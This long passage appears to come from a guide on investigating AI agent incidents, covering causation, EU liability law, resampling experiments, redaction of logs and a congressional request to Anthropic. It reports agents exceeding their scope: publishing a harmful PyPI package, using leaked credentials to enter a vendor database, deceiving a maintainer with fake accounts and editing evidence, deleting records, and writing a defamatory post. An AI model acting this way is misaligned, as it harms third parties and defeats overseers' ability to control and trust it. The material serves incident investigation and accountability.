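Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package during a hacking exercise that Anthropic had wrongly believed was sealed off from the internet. The package went onto PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic reported in July that the package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In its later assessment, Anthropic gave the same number but said it believed that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors that deliberately install new packages in isolated environments to check them. The 15 systems therefore show that the package had effects outside the exercise, but they are little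 evidence of harm.

One vendor was affected more seriously. Mythos 5 had published the package, the vendor's scanner leaked access credentials while installing it, and the model chose to use them to get into the vendor's live database. If any one of these steps had not happened, the model would not have reached the database this way, so each passes the but-for test as a cause. Anthropic describes a leak from only one of the 15 systems, which suggests that this vendor's set-up made a difference. The vendor's weakness doesn't excuse the model, though, because the model decided to use the credentials after they leaked.

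More causes appear further back in the chain of events. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the misconfiguration to Irregular, the outside partner that supplied the tests, whereas Anthropic described a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic also thought clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept the model off the internet.

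All of these may be true, and an organisation can truthfully emphasise whichever cause embarrasses it least. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, asked in Nolan's article who is ultimately responsible when an autonomous agent causes harm. The but-for test can't settle that question, because it identifies contributors but doesn't divide the blame among them.

Unauthorised access to a live database is a harm in itself. Whether anything worse followed depends on facts that the vendor is best placed to know, such as what the database contained, whether the model changed any of it and what the clean-up cost. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, goes further and states that Anthropic's models "directly caused" unauthorised access that resulted in harm to property. An AI system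 wrote the entry, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, warns readers not to report it as its official view. The description better fits another incident in the same group, in which Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records at a real company. In the package incident, the word "directly" omits the role of the vendor's scanner.

PyPI's security systems removed the package, which may have prevented more installations. Mythos 5 was preparing another package when its session timed out. The unfinished package had no effect on anyone, but a reviewer should record it as an attempt because it shows what the agent might have done with more time.

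In the other incident, an AISI test agent that also ran on Mythos 5 used invented identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on Reuters and AISI's technical report, shows that a student in Texas played a large part in the refusal. The student had warned the maintainer that the code was harmful, and two accounts run by the agent argued with the student in public. He didn't realise he was arguing with an AI agent and began to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was harmful, and the maintainer closed the request.

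Nobody can be sure whether the maintainer would have accepted the code without the student's warning. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that a free, deliberate and informed act by another person normally breaks the chain of responsibility. The vendor's scanner made no such choice because it installed packages routinely. The maintainer did make a choice, and rejecting the code prevented the harm. If the maintainer had accepted it, the decision would have rested on the agent's lies and so would not have been informed. On Hart and Honoré's view, the harm would still have traced back to the agent.

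In August, AISI said that its investigations had not found any resulting real-world harm, though some actions had had limited effects in contained circumstances. In October, it wrote that the incident had caused no real-world harm. This is a stronger claim about everyone the agent contacted, so it needs evidence from them as well. The student and the maintainer spent time on a fraudulent request, two developers received deceptive emails, and GitHub had to help clear up what the agent had left behind. AISI's October statement is right only if "harm" excludes these small but real effects.

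The agent also edited its submission after the student challenged it. A reviewer who saw only the edited version might conclude that there had never been an attempt. To test what caused the refusal, the reviewer needs the version that the student and the maintainer saw. A legal commentary published by Mondaq recommends that organisations consider whether agents need permission to edit systems that may later become evidence.

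| Case | Attempt | Effect | Harm | Who has the evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp with the label printed first | Agent entered a wrong address | The order record changed | The parcel was lost, but not because of the change | The courier |
| Mythos 5's package | The model published harmful code | 15 outside systems ran it, and the model entered one vendor's database | Unauthorised access at one vendor; any further damage needs the vendor's records | The vendor |
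| The maintainer | The agent submitted harmful code and vouched for it with fake accounts | Real people received its messages, but the code was not accepted | AISI found none | The maintainer and everyone the agent contacted |

The agent's transcript could be enough to establish the attempt in every row. It is much weaker evidence for the last two columns, because any harm would have happened to someone else, often after the run ended.

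### What the law requires

Regulators often need to hear about an incident before anyone has proved its cause. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident if a causal link is reasonably likely, even if the link is indirect. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, published for consultation in September 2025, gives the example of a doctor who harms a patient by relying on an AI system's misreading of a medical image. The doctor's decision does not break the causal link for reporting purposes.

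When a recruiter rejects people on a hiring agent's recommendation, a useful sample would contain the agent's entry in the applicant's file, the recruiter's decision and the time of each. If the recruiter rejected the applicant before the agent made its entry, the entry did not cause the rejection.

Article 73 allows a provider to send an incomplete report and finish it later, but the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Developers will be tempted to rewrite an agent's instructions or switch its model straight after an incident. If they don't keep the old version, nobody can test how it would have behaved.

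The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person who sues for compensation under the Directive must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused the damage. The Directive makes the defect and the causal link easier to prove, because the manufacturer often has most of the evidence, but the claimant must still prove the damage in full.

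Suppose a company sells an agent that tidies files on home computers, and a customer finds her family photographs missing. The Directive covers the destruction of personal data like hers, but not purely financial losses. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, while protecting trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective.

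Under the Directive, once the customer has established a defect, the court must also presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Missing photographs are typical damage from an agent that deletes the wrong folders. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult for her to prove a defect or a causal link, she needs to show only that it is likely, and the court must then presume it. The Directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, add that she should not have to explain how the AI system works.

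The company can best rebut these presumptions with tool-action records. If the agent deleted files at 21:14 but the computer's log shows the disk failed at 20:50, the photographs were gone before the agent acted. A company without logs would struggle to make this argument. It is less clear whether a court could presume a defect because the company never kept logs, since the disclosure duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal.

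The company cannot reduce its liability to the customer by showing that someone else contributed to the loss, such as a technician who had switched off her backups. A court may reduce the customer's compensation if she had carelessly switched them off herself.

Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, so the security vendor whose database Mythos 5 entered could not use it. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have presumed a causal link in some fault-based claims, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025. Businesses therefore depend on contracts and national law. The commentary on Mondaq suggests that breach of a platform's terms may be the most immediate legal route when an agent misbehaves there. GitHub confirmed that AISI's agent had broken its terms, and such a breach doesn't depend on whether the maintainer accepted the code.

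## Finding what made the agent act

When the shop's agent pays a refund it should not have paid, the payment firm's record looks the same whether a customer tricked the agent, the shop wrote careless instructions, or the model accepts claims too readily. The owner needs to know the cause to choose a fix, since blocking the customer won't correct bad instructions, and better instructions may not help if the problem is the model. The reviewer therefore has to trace what led the agent to pay the refund.

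### Where an action comes from

Suppose the shop's instructions require the agent to get a photo of the damage before refunding a broken item. A customer sends no photo but writes, "Your colleague already approved this yesterday," and the agent refunds €40 for a lamp. The shop and this case are invented.

| Possible source | In this case | Records to request |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | The customer's message claims an approval | The message exactly as the model received it |
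| The operator's settings | Another line in the instructions tells the agent to settle small complaints in one reply | The instructions, tool descriptions, permissions and model version in force that day |
| Text the agent read | A note on the order calls the customer a valued regular | Every tool result in the run, and any memory files from earlier runs |
| Other agents | A second agent that sorts complaints marked this one "approved" | The other agent's transcript, and any file or message board the two share |
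| The model's own tendencies | The model believes customers too easily | Reruns of the same transcript with other models, and the developer's training records |

Even a complete transcript can differ from the text the model saw. In long runs, many harnesses save space by replacing earlier text with a summary, which is called compaction. Anthropic found that compaction can change a model's answers. Its researchers paused a recorded run of Claude Mythos 5 at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might had fallen to almost nothing, then jumped to about 40% after the second compaction. The reviewer should ask for the summaries as well as the full transcript.

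Other agents matter more as a cause of an agent's actions when operators run agents in groups. About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face through a shared message board. According to METR, some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and the attack grew out of these joint projects. A reviewer with only one agent's transcript could see that it had taken part, but would need the board's messages to see which agent had proposed what.

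A single run is rarely enough to separate these sources, because the model receives most of them as one stretch of text, and its training shapes how it responds to all of it. Lin and colleagues note that a record of a run shows what information the agent had and what it did, but not what the model relied on. In their tests, agents sometimes retrieved relevant information and then acted even though the decisive evidence was missing. Chance also plays a part, since a model can respond differently to the same text.

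Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text, called the chain of thought, may leave out what drove the action or give a reason that had little to do with it. Asking the model afterwards has similar problems. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to access a real company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model admitted every time that it had none. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to one question, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read.

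### Rerunning the recorded run

A better method is to change one possible source and see whether the agent still acts. Researchers call this resampling. They restart the model from a point in a recorded run, usually many times, and compare the results with and without the change. For the shop's refund, the steps are:

1. Find the point just before the model called `issue_refund`.
2. Rebuild the text the model had at that point, and use the same model version and settings.
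3. Replace the real tools with simulated ones, so that the reruns don't pay anyone.
4. Restart the model 50 times with nothing changed, and count the refunds.
5. Remove the sentence about the colleague's approval, restart the model another 50 times, and count again.

The unchanged reruns show whether the original action was typical. If the agent had issued a refund in only 2 of those 50, the recorded refund would have been a fluke, and removing the sentence could not have lowered the rate much.

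| Version of the transcript | Refunds in 50 reruns | Rate | 95% range (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 41 | 82% | 69% to 90% |
| Without the sentence | 3 | 6% | 2% to 16% |

The ranges are far apart, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. At this point in this conversation, the sentence made a refund far more likely. The agent refunded about 82% of the time with the sentence and about 6% without it, so the sentence accounts for 76 of the 82 percentage points. If the sentence never makes the agent less willing to refund, there is about a 93% chance that the €40 refund the shop actually paid depended on it.

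The test cannot show that the customer lied, because a colleague may really have approved the refund by telephone. To find out, the reviewer has to ask the staff or check the approvals log. The test also cannot show which part of the sentence mattered. The reviewer could replace the sentence with "Your colleague was very friendly yesterday" to see whether the claim of approval made the difference or any mention of a colleague would have had the same effect.

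The result may not apply to other customers, because all 100 reruns start from one conversation. Running 1,000 more would only measure that conversation more precisely. To learn whether the agent generally acts on such claims, the reviewer should insert the sentence into 50 different conversations and compare each one with its original.

The shop's instructions may be a cause too. Suppose the reviewer restores the customer's sentence, deletes the line about settling small complaints in one reply, and sees 10 refunds in 50. Deleting that line lowered the rate by 62 percentage points, and deleting the customer's sentence lowered it by 76. The two figures add up to more than 100 because the refund usually needed both. So it would be wrong to report that the customer was 76% responsible and the shop 62%, or to scale the figures down to total 100.

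A small shop can afford this test, since it needs only a saved transcript and a few hundred requests to the model. Time is the more serious obstacle, because once the supplier withdraws that version of the model, nobody outside the supplier can repeat the run, and a newer model's behaviour is weak evidence of what the old one would have done.

### What Anthropic found in its own incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic used resampling to study three incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, so Anthropic investigated whether they had caused harm because they believed everything was simulated, as much of their reasoning suggested.

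The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Mythos 5, whose harmful software package ended up on 15 outside systems. The researchers showed the tool outputs from that run one at a time to separate instances of Mythos 5 and asked whether each was evidence of a real or a simulated system. These instances labelled 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly noted such evidence only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It had described the outputs as part of the simulation in 72% of actions and ignored the question in the other 27%.

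The comparison probably overstates the gap, because the separate instances were asked a direct question that nobody had asked during the run. But that can't explain why the model so often described the same kind of evidence as simulated. Anthropic concluded that the earlier context had biased how the model interpreted the evidence, and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

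The researchers then restarted Mythos 5 just as it was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its rate of out-of-bounds actions stayed near 45%. When they restarted it from an earlier point, before it had done anything harmful, that rate stayed between about 74% and 89% whatever they added.

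This is a strong warning to reviewers against treating the chain of thought as the cause of an action. A model that wrote "this may be real" continued about as often as one that didn't. However, the 88% includes hedged statements, and the added signs still left room for doubt. Evidence of reality could stop Mythos 5, but only when it was unambiguous. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

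The model's own earlier actions also seem to have made it more likely to continue. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in the text, and in 40% when three turns of its own activity followed it. The other two incidents had the same pattern. A reviewer who finds the right rule in an agent's instructions should therefore check how much text came between the rule and the action, because a rule at the start of a long run may have less influence than one the model has just received.

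In the second incident, the internal research model stopped by itself after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic restarted it from that point and let it take up to 10 more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. If every stretch of 10 actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If they are not, the model might have gone on indefinitely.

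The model never stopped when the company's name was replaced with a fictitious one, and it always stopped when a statement that the target was real was added to its reasoning. The real name therefore contributed to the decision to stop, although it was not enough on most reruns.

The operator's settings mattered in the same incident. The model had begun looking elsewhere after its intended target shut down. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, it gave up within four turns of the shutdown in every rerun. In the fourth incident, which Anthropic has examined less closely, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit after it accidentally made its own target unreachable. A harness fault stopped the quit command from working, and the model tried to quit seven more times during the run. Its later intrusion still needs explaining, but a reviewer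 who blamed only the model would overlook a fault that the operator could fix in an afternoon.

Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company and wrongly assumed that the exercise covered it. Signs that the company was real should therefore have little effect on what the model does, but signs that the model lacked permission might have a large effect. The table gives the share of reruns in which it acted against the company's system.

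| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, get past access controls or scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | About 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 50% | 16.7% | About 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | About 23% |
| A note to the model that access was prohibited | 0% | 0% | 0% |

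This is the clearest of the three results because the two kinds of clue had very different effects. It suggests that Opus 4.7 acted on a mistaken assumption about permission, and that telling it otherwise would have prevented much of the damage.

Anthropic lists several limits. Its edits and simulated tool responses could not perfectly reproduce the original environment, and in the longer reruns another Claude model made up the tool responses. The reruns also began partway through the original run, so a model may have misbehaved partly because the earlier text already contained misbehaviour. Other models graded most of the results, and people could not check every grade. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate, because a grader that is too strict will usually be too strict in both conditions.

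Another of its experiments started from the same moment in the Mythos 5 run, and the model went ahead with its plan on the next turn in about 77% of reruns, compared with 45% in the experiment with added evidence. The two experiments covered different numbers of turns and counted different behaviour, so a finding that cites either figure should also define it.

### The model's own tendencies

Researchers can test whether an action came from a model's tendencies or its circumstances by putting a different model in the same position. When Anthropic restarted nine models from the moment Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 declined to go ahead in about 23% of reruns, the lowest rate, while Claude Opus 5 declined every time. The circumstances alone do not explain what Mythos 5 did. But Opus 5 almost never held back in the internal model's transcript, so a model that behaves well in one situation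 may not in another.

These tests are unnatural in that each model inherits a history that another model wrote. Anthropic also ran simulated exercises from the start, with 150 runs for each model. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of its runs, against 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The software running these exercises tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised every rate. The models also acted harmfully only when they correctly described at least part of the situation as fake.

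Another simulation copied parts of the Hugging Face attack, including notes from other agents on how to carry it out. None of Anthropic's production models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in a way that encouraged cheating attacked in 38% of runs. All the models had access to the notes, so training made the difference here. The simulation was simplified and included none of OpenAI's models, so it cannot show why the real attack happened.

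Tracing a tendency back to particular training is much harder. Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it learned that leaving out some training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible had probably made the bias worse. It trained a second copy from a midpoint in Mythos 5's training, with more of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, that copy averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1.

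Only a developer can run that experiment. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see what changes. The shop's reviewer won't have this access, so they should report only how the model behaves and leave open how it came to behave that way.

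### Changing one action

Resampling a whole run is a weak way to find which of the agent's own steps ruined a task. The agent may take a different path from the first step onward, so the reviewer can't tell whether the change or luck produced the new result. In *TwinCheck*, Dai and Huang (2026) dealt with this by replaying the agent's recorded actions exactly, up to the one their software replaced.

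They tested the method with GPT-5.6 Sol on 159 tasks that involved several rounds of tool calls. The software replaced an action only when the record contained a specific sign of error, such as a call that undid an earlier step without a request from the user. The success rate rose from 45.3% to 58.5%, as 21 failed tasks became successes and none of the successful ones failed.

This is good evidence about one kind of mistake. All 37 rescued tasks, from this set and a later one, involved controlling a vehicle, and each was rescued by removing the same unrequested reversal. The agent also generates new behaviour after a replacement, so luck could have contributed to an individual rescue.

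The shop could use this method on the refund that timed out. The reviewer could replay the run up to the point where the agent repeats the refund, replace that call with a look-up at a simulated payment firm, and see whether the customer still receives €80. Dai and Huang also cite DoVer, which tests suspected causes through targeted reruns, and AttriGuard, which replays a run to check whether a tool call depends on untrusted text. A check like AttriGuard's could catch a planted instruction before the agent acts on it, but would add at least one extra model request for each call it checks.

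### How much a person did

Resampling can show that an instruction mattered, but the reviewer still has to find out who gave it. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a campaign it had detected in mid-September. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against around 30 organisations. PC Gamer put the company's estimate of AI's share of the work in its headline, *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

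Many security specialists doubted Anthropic's claim about how autonomous the attack was. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported objections from outside researchers, and Murray's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) noted that many in the industry found AI's actual role unclear. According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), the security expert Kevin Beaumont criticised the complete lack of indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same intruder has been in their systems.

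Publishing those traces would have helped outsiders confirm the intrusions, but not the 80–90% estimate, because an intruder's network address is the same whether a person or a model sent the command. To check the estimate, a reviewer would need the operators' prompts, the model's actions, the time of each, and a definition of what the percentage measures. If it counts actions, a thousand automated look-ups outweigh one human decision about whom to attack, even though the decision matters more.

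In a 2026 case, an intruder ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on someone else's server, and the owner copied the working directory before cleaning up. Researchers at OALABS, a security research group, recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions, including the intruder's prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' reasoning. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* counts at least 14 breached companies.

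The prompts show unusually clearly who did what. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) quotes the researchers' finding that the intruder often gave vague instructions and left the agent to work out the rest. The person chose to break in and kept the work going, while the agent supplied much of the skill. The intruder also presented the requests as authorised security testing, and the logs contain only 10 policy violations, nine from Claude and one from Codex. That false claim may have made the agents cooperate. Clues about permission changed Opus 4.7's behaviour, and rerunning some sessions without the claim would test whether it had a similar effect here.

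The Claude installation had belonged to a software developer, and the intruder had copied it with its history, so the logs also mixed sessions about ordinary website work with sessions about breaking into companies. OALABS separated them by sorting everything by time. A reviewer who assumed that one installation meant one user could have blamed the developer, who was a victim. Even a complete set of sessions leaves out anything the intruder did without the agent.

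### The post about a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it. An article of about 1,100 words attacking him personally then appeared on the agent's blog. Nobody knew who ran the agent, and people disagreed about whether it had acted alone.

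Shambaugh found in public records that the agent was active on GitHub for 59 hours without a break, at regular intervals day and night. The article appeared eight hours into that stretch. This pattern is good evidence that software was doing the routine work, but much weaker evidence that the agent produced the article unprompted, because the owner could have sent a single message at any time during those hours.

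The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the owner came forward anonymously about a week later and called the project a social experiment. The owner denied ordering the article or reading it before publication, and said they had supervised the agent little and sent it replies of five to ten words. The agent had run on OpenClaw, open-source software for autonomous agents, with a personality file that called it a programming "God" and told it not to stand down.

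The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's own account, weighs three explanations:

| Explanation | His odds | Evidence for it | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the article by itself | 75% | The speed of the work, the style of the writing, and a later apology with no further attacks | The full transcript, including the owner's messages |
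| The owner ordered or approved it | 20% | The owner is anonymous, could send messages throughout and waited six days to come forward | The same transcript |
| A person wrote it and pretended to be an agent | 5% | No attack of this type was known before | Logs from the companies that supplied the models |

The odds are the target's own judgement, but he published evidence both for and against his preferred explanation. The personality file the owner released matches one the agent had posted on its blog, but the owner could have posted there too, so the match doesn't rule out that the owner made the file up.

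Even if the agent acted alone, its owner may still have caused the article through the file. OpenClaw's default file invites the agent to edit it, and the owner did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared. If the owner wrote the line, it counts as one of the operator's settings. If the agent added it after reading other agents' posts on Moltbook, a social network for agents, it came partly from those agents and partly from the model.

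Someone could give the published file and Shambaugh's rejection to a model 50 times and count how often it writes an attack. A high rate would show that the file was enough to produce one, but would not rule out that someone had asked for this one. The tester would also have to guess which model to use, because the owner had switched between several from different suppliers. That also means no single supplier has the whole record. The owner's messages and the earlier versions of the file, if they still exist, would be on the machine that ran the agent, which only the owner controls.

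## Protecting confidential material

To find out why an agent acted, a reviewer needs the text exactly as the model received it. In the invented shop, that text includes customers' names, home addresses and whatever else they wrote about themselves. The owner can't hand it all over, but a version with everything sensitive removed would be little use to the reviewer. The owner and reviewer need to agree on redaction (removing or masking parts of a record before sharing it) that protects people and still lets the reviewer check what happened.

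### What a sample exposes

The private material in a sample of chatbot text is mostly what users chose to type, but tool calls bring in much more. When the shop's agent calls `read_order` to check the price of a lamp, the result also contains the customer's name, address and payment reference. An agent that gets into someone else's system can collect data about people who have never dealt with its operator.

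| Material | Where it turns up | What could happen if it gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' data | Tool results, emails, the customer's messages | Strangers learn where someone lives and what they bought |
| Live credentials | Harness logs, settings files, command output | Anyone who reads the record can use the account |
| Victims' names | Addresses of systems the agent entered | Other attackers learn whose defences failed |
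| Unfixed weaknesses | The sequence of calls that worked | Readers can repeat the attack |
| Trade secrets | Instructions, tool descriptions, harness settings | Competitors copy them |
| Model reasoning | The text between tool calls | Rivals study it or train their own models on it |

One transcript can contain nearly all of these. Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic would probably expose the company a second time if it published those runs in full.

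The same secret tends to appear in several places. For example, the model may repeat a customer's address from a tool result in its reasoning and in an email. Masking only the address field would leave the other copies readable, so redactors should search the whole record for the value itself.

Each additional copy of a sample gives attackers another chance to steal it, and reviewers are targets too. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March, and had probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

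### One refund before and after redaction

Here is the record of the €40 lamp refund, with invented details. The reviewer wants to know whether the money moved, whether the shop's rules allowed the refund and whether the agent had grounds for it.

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Run and call | `run_3381`, `call_07` | Unchanged |
| Customer | Marta Keller | Customer A17 |
| Email | marta.keller@example.com | A17@example.com |
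| Delivery address | 14 Lindenweg, Graz | Address B05 |
| Order | 2093 | Order C22 |
| Order contents | Lamp €40, other items €70 | Unchanged |
| Customer's message | "The lamp arrived broken. I was in hospital, so I only opened it today." | "The lamp arrived broken. [Health reason for reporting late.]" |
| Refund | `rf_5518`, €40 | Unchanged |
| Time | 14:02:11 UTC | Unchanged |
| Permission decision | Allowed, under €50 | Unchanged |
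| Shop's secret key | The full key | [Key removed] |

The refund identifier stays because the reviewer needs it to find the refund in the payment firm's export, and it means nothing to someone without access to the shop's account. The courier prints the order number on the parcel, so the shop must replace it everywhere, including in the inputs of the tool call, where the model also wrote "2093".

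Blacking out every identifier would have been quicker, but the reviewer would then have had to match refunds by amount and time, which is unreliable.

Even careful redaction can hide the cause of a mistake. Suppose the agent refunds the wrong person because two customers have the same surname. After redaction they are A17 and A31, so the reviewer can see that the agent mixed them up but not why. The shop can solve this by adding a note that the surnames match. Masking a whole email address would also hide mistakes like those in the Singapore and Korea tests, where agents guessed addresses with the wrong domain. The shop therefore left the part after the @ sign visible.

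### What each method costs the reviewer

Masking replaces a value with a label such as "[address]". It suits anything the reviewer never needs, like the shop's secret key. But the reviewer can't compare masked values to see, for example, whether ten refunds for broken lamps all went to one address. The shop should also cancel any key that appears in the sample and issue a new one, so that any copy it failed to mask is useless.

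A consistent pseudonym, such as "Customer A17", replaces a value with the same stand-in every time. The reviewer can then spot repeat refunds, while the shop keeps the table that matches the stand-ins to real people. But a long enough record of one person's behaviour can identify them without a name. In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with users' names replaced by numbers. Because each user's searches shared a number, reporters at *The New York Times* were able to read them together and identify a woman in Georgia. A shop can reduce this risk by sharing a shorter period or fewer records per customer.

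Some operators hide confidential values by replacing them with hashes, the fingerprints that reveal changes to a log. Nobody can calculate an order number from its hash, but anyone can hash every possible order number and see which result matches. The shop's order numbers have four digits, so there are only 10,000 to try.

Hashing the whole tool call doesn't help much. The inputs to `issue_refund` are an order number, an amount and a currency. With 10,000 possible order numbers and refunds of up to €50 in one-cent steps, there are 50 million possible calls in euros. A laptop that computes 10 million hashes a second would try them all in five seconds, so the fingerprints in Sharif's log format don't keep a short, predictable call secret.

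A keyed hash fixes this by mixing in a secret:

code = HMAC-SHA-256(secret key, order number)

HMAC is a standard way to combine a key with a hash function. An outsider who lacks the key cannot test guesses at the order number behind a code. If two logs use the same key, an order number gets the same code in both, so their entries still match. The number must have the same format in both logs, because "2093" and "#2093" give unrelated codes. The shop should use a new key for each review so that two reviewers cannot combine their samples.

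Who holds that key affects the evidence. If the shop holds it, the shop must process the payment firm's export before the reviewer reads it, so the export is no longer independent of the shop. If the reviewer holds it, the reviewer can use it to guess the order numbers. The shop's accountant could apply the key to both logs and pass on the results, but here it is easier to match on the refund identifier and leave order numbers out of the export.

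A summary replaces a passage with a description, as in the note about a health reason. It preserves the meaning as the summariser understood it, but makes a faithful rerun impossible. If the shop had summarised "Your colleague already approved this yesterday" as "customer asks for refund", the reviewer would never learn that the sentence had caused the refund. If the reviewer plans to restart the model from a recorded run, the shop has to do it with the original text, perhaps on its own computers while the reviewer watches.

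Reading on site lets the reviewer see everything but take away only notes or approved extracts. It protects the records well but takes the most time. The reviewer also depends on the operator's equipment, and nobody else can check the work later.

Whichever method the shop uses, the reviewer should compare some records with their originals. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the public, redacted version of its report and the unredacted one. The reviewer could pick 10 of the 100 refunds at random and read the originals at the shop. Even if the redactions hid nothing important in those 10, they could still hide something important in up to about a quarter of the 100. The guarantee is weak, but an owner who doesn't know which 10 the reviewer will choose has good reason to redact all 100 honestly.

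### Congress asks Anthropic for its logs

On 10 August 2026, 22 members of the US House of Representatives wrote to Anthropic about the three hacking incidents it had disclosed in July. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), they asked the company to release the logs publicly and answer 17 questions within two weeks. They were willing to accept a detailed description of the models' reasoning instead of the raw text, but offered no such alternative for the logs.

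Anthropic replied on 24 August without releasing the logs. Casar, a Democrat from Texas who had led the request, wrote back on 2 September that the reply was insufficient. Casar (2026) listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, such as which period and models the 141,006 reviewed runs covered. The most notable omission, in his view, was the number of times in the past year that a model deployed inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. The company had also assured him that its production safeguards would have prevented the behaviour, which he called "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate while you withhold the logs."

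That is a fair objection, although an outsider would need both the logs and the safeguards to test the claim. Anthropic later ran such a test itself and found that the anti-hacking filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents. A separate filter, which blocks dangerous actions when its coding agent works unsupervised, would have blocked two.

Casar was also right to doubt the company's account. His second letter asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that there had been only three incidents, and in September Anthropic disclosed the fourth. The August letter had questioned Anthropic's view that the incidents were operational failures, which seemed to rest on what the models had written in their reasoning. In September, Anthropic accepted that it should not have used that reasoning to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

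The passages Casar quotes from Anthropic's reply give no reason for withholding the logs. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argued more generally that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. A stronger reason for withholding the incident logs is that they concern companies that Anthropic had not named and whose credentials and data its models had taken. Those companies had already been breached once and had not asked for the details to become public.

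But these reasons support redacting the logs, not withholding all of them. They are also a poor excuse for not answering the question about internal models, because a count would not identify any customer or victim. If Anthropic had no count, it could have told him so.

In September, Anthropic published the transcript of the run in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package. Anthropic said it did so to let others build on its analysis, so it is unclear whether the letters had any influence. Of the seven runs, it chose to publish the one whose behaviour worried it most, which makes a flattering selection unlikely. The transcript can show how the model tried to raise money, which was another of Casar's questions. Anthropic reported that the model had tried to use credentials for payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency. A single transcript cannot show how often Anthropic's models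 leave their containers.

The members' letter had no legal force because individual members of Congress, unlike committees, cannot issue subpoenas. A narrower request might have been harder to refuse. The members could have asked for the count, the list of actions with the victims' details masked, and permission for committee staff to read the rest in private.

### METR's terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

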